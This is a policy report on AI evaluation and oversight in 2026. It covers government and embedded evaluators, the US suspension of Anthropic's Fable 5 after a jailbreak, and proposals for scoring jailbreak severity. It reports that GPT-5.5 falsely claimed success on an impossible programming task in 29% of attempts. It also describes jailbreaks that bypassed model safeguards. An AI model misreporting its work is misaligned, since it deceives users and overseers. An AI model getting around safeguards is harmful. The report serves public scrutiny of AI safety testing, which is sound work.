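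OpenAI's report does include much that a company protecting its sales might have left out, such as AISI's jailbreak and the failure to confirm the repair. Four months later, before it had finished testing, the company announced that Astra might be Critical. Developers also have the engineers, computing power and knowledge of the model to run searches that no agency could easily copy. These are good reasons to use developers' evidence but weaker reasons to leave the verdict to them, because readers can't know which results a company chose not to report.

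Critics say government evaluators lack staff, time and independence. In September CAISI had six teams, and NIST's *Careers at CAISI* listed all six as "not hiring at this time". The staffing problem extends to the classified tests. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, is one of the three agencies responsible for setting them up. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

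CAISI's leadership has been just as unstable. Khanna writes that the administration removed Collin Burns four days after he became the centre's head in April, and that many people blamed its hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then ran the centre temporarily. Khanna belongs to the opposing party, but these departures are a matter of record. Evaluators who might lose their jobs for having worked at a particular company are poorly placed to report unwelcome findings about that company or its rivals.

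Government testing can avoid these faults, as Britain's AISI shows. It is better funded, publishes under its own name and has no large national developer to protect. Political control can also be appropriate, since elected officials should decide how much risk a country accepts. It becomes a problem when those officials can also choose which test results the public sees.

Taylor, who established the American testing centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the ability to check AI systems is falling behind the systems. Taylor calls for public, standardised tests whose results people can interpret. Public tests would make it harder for evaluators or developers to hide a bad result, but evaluators would still need some private tests that developers can't train for.

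### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators stand between the two sides. They don't sell the model and don't answer to a minister, but they rely on developers for access. Three of them tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI summarised their findings in its report:

- Irregular found that the model solved seven of 11 long hacking challenges at least once, compared with five for GPT-5.4, and that each success cost much less. It judged that the model gave significant help to novice and moderately skilled hackers, but was still limited by weaknesses such as poor operational security.
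- SecureBio found that the model beat every human expert score on its knowledge tests. It remained concerned that the model could help experts plan sophisticated work.
- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. The model falsely said it had succeeded in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

These findings are probably more critical than a company would have written about itself. But SecureBio had only eight days, from 2 to 9 April, and it tested versions slightly different from the one OpenAI released. On one test, the model refused so often, even with OpenAI's biological content filters off, that the results were hard to interpret.

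Two developers have since offered some evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. The company compared these staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

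OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, who each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Having people work inside a company for months is better than short visits, such as the six days METR had at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. People who stay that long can see models the company never plans to release, watch how it handles a worrying result and notice when a promised test doesn't happen.

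METR's staff have less power at Anthropic than bank examiners have at a bank. Examiners work for regulators, and a bank can't dismiss them for findings it dislikes. METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation and can't order it to do anything. The redactions also matter more than they would at a bank, because the details an AI company most wants to keep confidential may be the ones that explain how dangerous a model is.

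AISI couldn't check GPT-5.5's final safeguards in April after OpenAI fixed the configuration problem. An embedded evaluator could have checked them, but could not have told OpenAI whether a foreign intelligence service already knew how to bypass them. To do that, some embedded evaluators would need security clearances and a formal link to the agencies in TRAINS, along with a guarantee that neither the company nor the government could suppress their unclassified conclusions.

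## What happened when Washington and Anthropic disagreed about Fable 5?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its public model Fable 5 because researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. Officials believed the jailbreak gave people access to a dangerous hacking tool. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could already do everything the jailbreak had made Fable 5 do. The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, and there was still none in December.

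### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. It set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin.

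Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak and told the company. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, and added that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. The White House asked the NSA to help review the findings, and the agency concluded that Fable 5's guardrails could be removed, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

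On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The requirement also applied inside the United States, because export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026).

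The government did not publish the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued that evening, said Lutnick had given no specific details of the security concern.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and added about 50 more after the government approved the list. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecoms firm when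 the government asked.

By 16 June talks had reached an impasse. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5, the less protected model, first makes sense if officials cared most about who would use it. They lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for testing.

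### OpenAI's limited release

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model's release while the administration built its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access one customer at a time, Quartz (2026) reported. According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary but said it should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work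 tool*, 2026).

OpenAI lost about two weeks of sales to the wider public because of the request. Anthropic lost about as much time and also had to cut off customers who had already begun to rely on its models.

### What each side thought the jailbreak proved

Officials made the stronger claim about what the jailbreak exposed, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, an administration adviser, argued that Anthropic had itself called Mythos a cyber weapon that needed regulation, so the company was responsible for fixing the flaw (Coinlive).

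Officials also faulted Anthropic's response. Fox Business reported that officials had told the company this launch would be the first test of the June executive order. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) cites a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic at first maintained that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A White House official told Politico that the government had imposed controls only after begging the company for hours to cooperate (IAPP).

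Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch. People close to the company said it never refused to fix anything and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Almost all these accounts of the calls come from unnamed people on one side or the other, so the public can't tell who was being unreasonable.

Anthropic reported that other models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tested could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model.

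Anthropic is a party to the dispute and ran this comparison itself, but it has some outside support. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, quotes a security researcher who read the findings and thought they showed the model doing normal defensive work.

But Anthropic's account also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration in which the technique identified minor, previously known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until 30 June. Anthropic's list of tasks that Fable 5 should block, published in July, includes developing exploits. The jailbreak therefore seems to have produced something the safeguards were meant to stop, even if an attacker could easily have got it elsewhere.

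CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the original and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, government testers praised the same safeguards that other officials had considered too weak to leave in public use. CAISI has not published its results, so outsiders cannot check the wording or the basis for it.

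CAISI's reported view doesn't contradict the NSA's, because very strong safeguards can still fail against a skilled and patient attacker. An outside test in July by the non-profit FAR.AI gave some support to CAISI's view. Testing four models' safeguards under identical conditions, FAR.AI could not break those of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but needed less than $300 to defeat those of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026)). By then Fable 5 had its new classifier, so the result doesn't show how well the June version would have done.

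### Full ability or extra ability?

Officials judged Fable 5 by what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic used the current baseline from the dispute over uplift, judging the jailbreak by what it gave an attacker beyond the tools already available.

Suppose the underlying model can do 50 dangerous tasks that no other public model can. A narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only one kind of behaviour, may expose none of them, while a universal jailbreak would expose all 50. If finding a narrow jailbreak raises from 2% to 10% the chance that someone will find a universal one within a month, the expected number of exposed tasks rises from one to five. Officials would then be right that the model had become riskier, even though Anthropic would be right that the narrow jailbreak itself had exposed nothing new.

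The size of that increase depends on how easily attackers can widen a narrow jailbreak. Britain's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which cites Anthropic's safety report. But Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

Judging a model only by its full ability would keep every model as capable as Mythos off the public market, because no developer can make safeguards perfect. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. Anthropic's criterion can be too lenient, because it can make an early warning look harmless.

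On the public evidence, officials had a good case for demanding a quick fix but a weak one for removing the model. They have published nothing showing that the jailbreak exposed abilities unique to Mythos, and they let Fable 5 return once Anthropic blocked one behaviour and promised closer cooperation. They may have had classified evidence of something worse. If so, they could have said, without revealing the method, how many tasks the NSA tried and how many of those tasks weaker models could do.

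### Legal and policy objections

The Commerce Department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies exporting chips to China, but never one this broad.

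Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design these powers for AI systems that the public uses over the internet, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Reddie (2026) adds in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that such models normally stay on American servers, so foreign users get access to an ability without possessing the technology.

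R Street criticised the government for publishing no criteria and taking no action against comparable models. Allies also lost a defensive tool. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Under a presidential memorandum issued a week before the order, no company should be able to cut off AI systems on which American forces depend. Just Security pointed out that the government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in this way.

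In the government's defence, it had few other tools. The June executive order created only a voluntary process, and Congress had passed no law for recalling a model. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it followed a transparent process set out in law.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks used in hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has four axes:

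| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other models or tools can do the same | The output matches or greatly speeds up an expert's work and could do severe harm |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | A single software flaw | Many different tasks |
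| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Anyone can find it online |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If that multiple were five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one. A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

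Assessors can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to fix it, or if attackers could combine it with another jailbreak. The option to raise the level corrects a weakness of adding scores, which might otherwise give a modest total to a narrow technique that produced one disastrous result. But it doesn't stop an assessor from choosing low scores in the first place.

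According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic's examples include a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack, which Anthropic rates CJS-4. It rates a database attack found in common tutorials CJS-0.

Another example uses Log4Shell, a real flaw in a software component that countless programs used to log their activity. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because an attacker would have learned of a way into a huge number of systems. The same output today would bring no capability gain and a CJS level of zero, because the baseline has changed and every security scanner now detects the flaw.

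By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. If the jailbreak unlocked all of Mythos's hacking abilities, as officials said, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. The scale could not have settled the argument in June, but it would have given both sides the same test, which was whether weaker models could produce the same results.

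The scale also builds in Anthropic's side of the argument. It measures how much ability a jailbreak exposes beyond a baseline that rises as other models improve. Now that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, a jailbreak that exposed all of Mythos 5's hacking ability might score little or nothing for capability gain. That is reasonable for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government that tracked only these scores could see them fall while the danger from hacking grew.

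### Who should do the scoring?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, for two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, to run a permanent process for jailbreak reports. They would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, assess its severity and decide what to disclose. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

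CNAS would judge severity by how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. It would also consider depth, which the CJS scale lacks. Depth is whether the jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. This matters in hacking because a model that can complete a whole attack is far more useful than one that answers a single question.

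The government's response would depend on the result, and could range from a repair to identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, an end to public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

Trying the jailbreak on other models would have tested Anthropic's main claim within days. But a process run by CAISI and the NSA would need some outside check, because CAISI still has no permanent leader and, if the Post's report is right, the NSA wanted export controls before anyone at Amazon found the jailbreak.

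Leaving the scoring to developers is no better. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the CJS effort but objects that companies grade jailbreaks of their own models, often by secret rules, and understate their severity to protect their reputations. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

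They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected company and the government at the same time, and let researchers publish after the companies have had time to make repairs. The software industry has had a similar body since 1988.

Amazon illustrates the companies' conflicting interests. It found the jailbreak, is helping to write the scale, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and also competes with it, as CEPA points out. A high score would hurt Amazon's investment but help it compete.

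Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, argues that a jailbreak would get the same CJS score in a customer service chatbot as in a model that controls a company's servers, where it is much more dangerous. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar limitation. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS, partly because a score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The newsletter's author has a stake in the outcome because he helped found a rival scoring project at OWASP, a software security group.

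No shared standard had been adopted by early December 2026. In the latest step, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, 10 November 2026). The proposal may have a better chance than the CJS scale of being adopted across the industry, because the forum's members include OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners on that scale. However, the proposal comes from the companies whose models it would grade.
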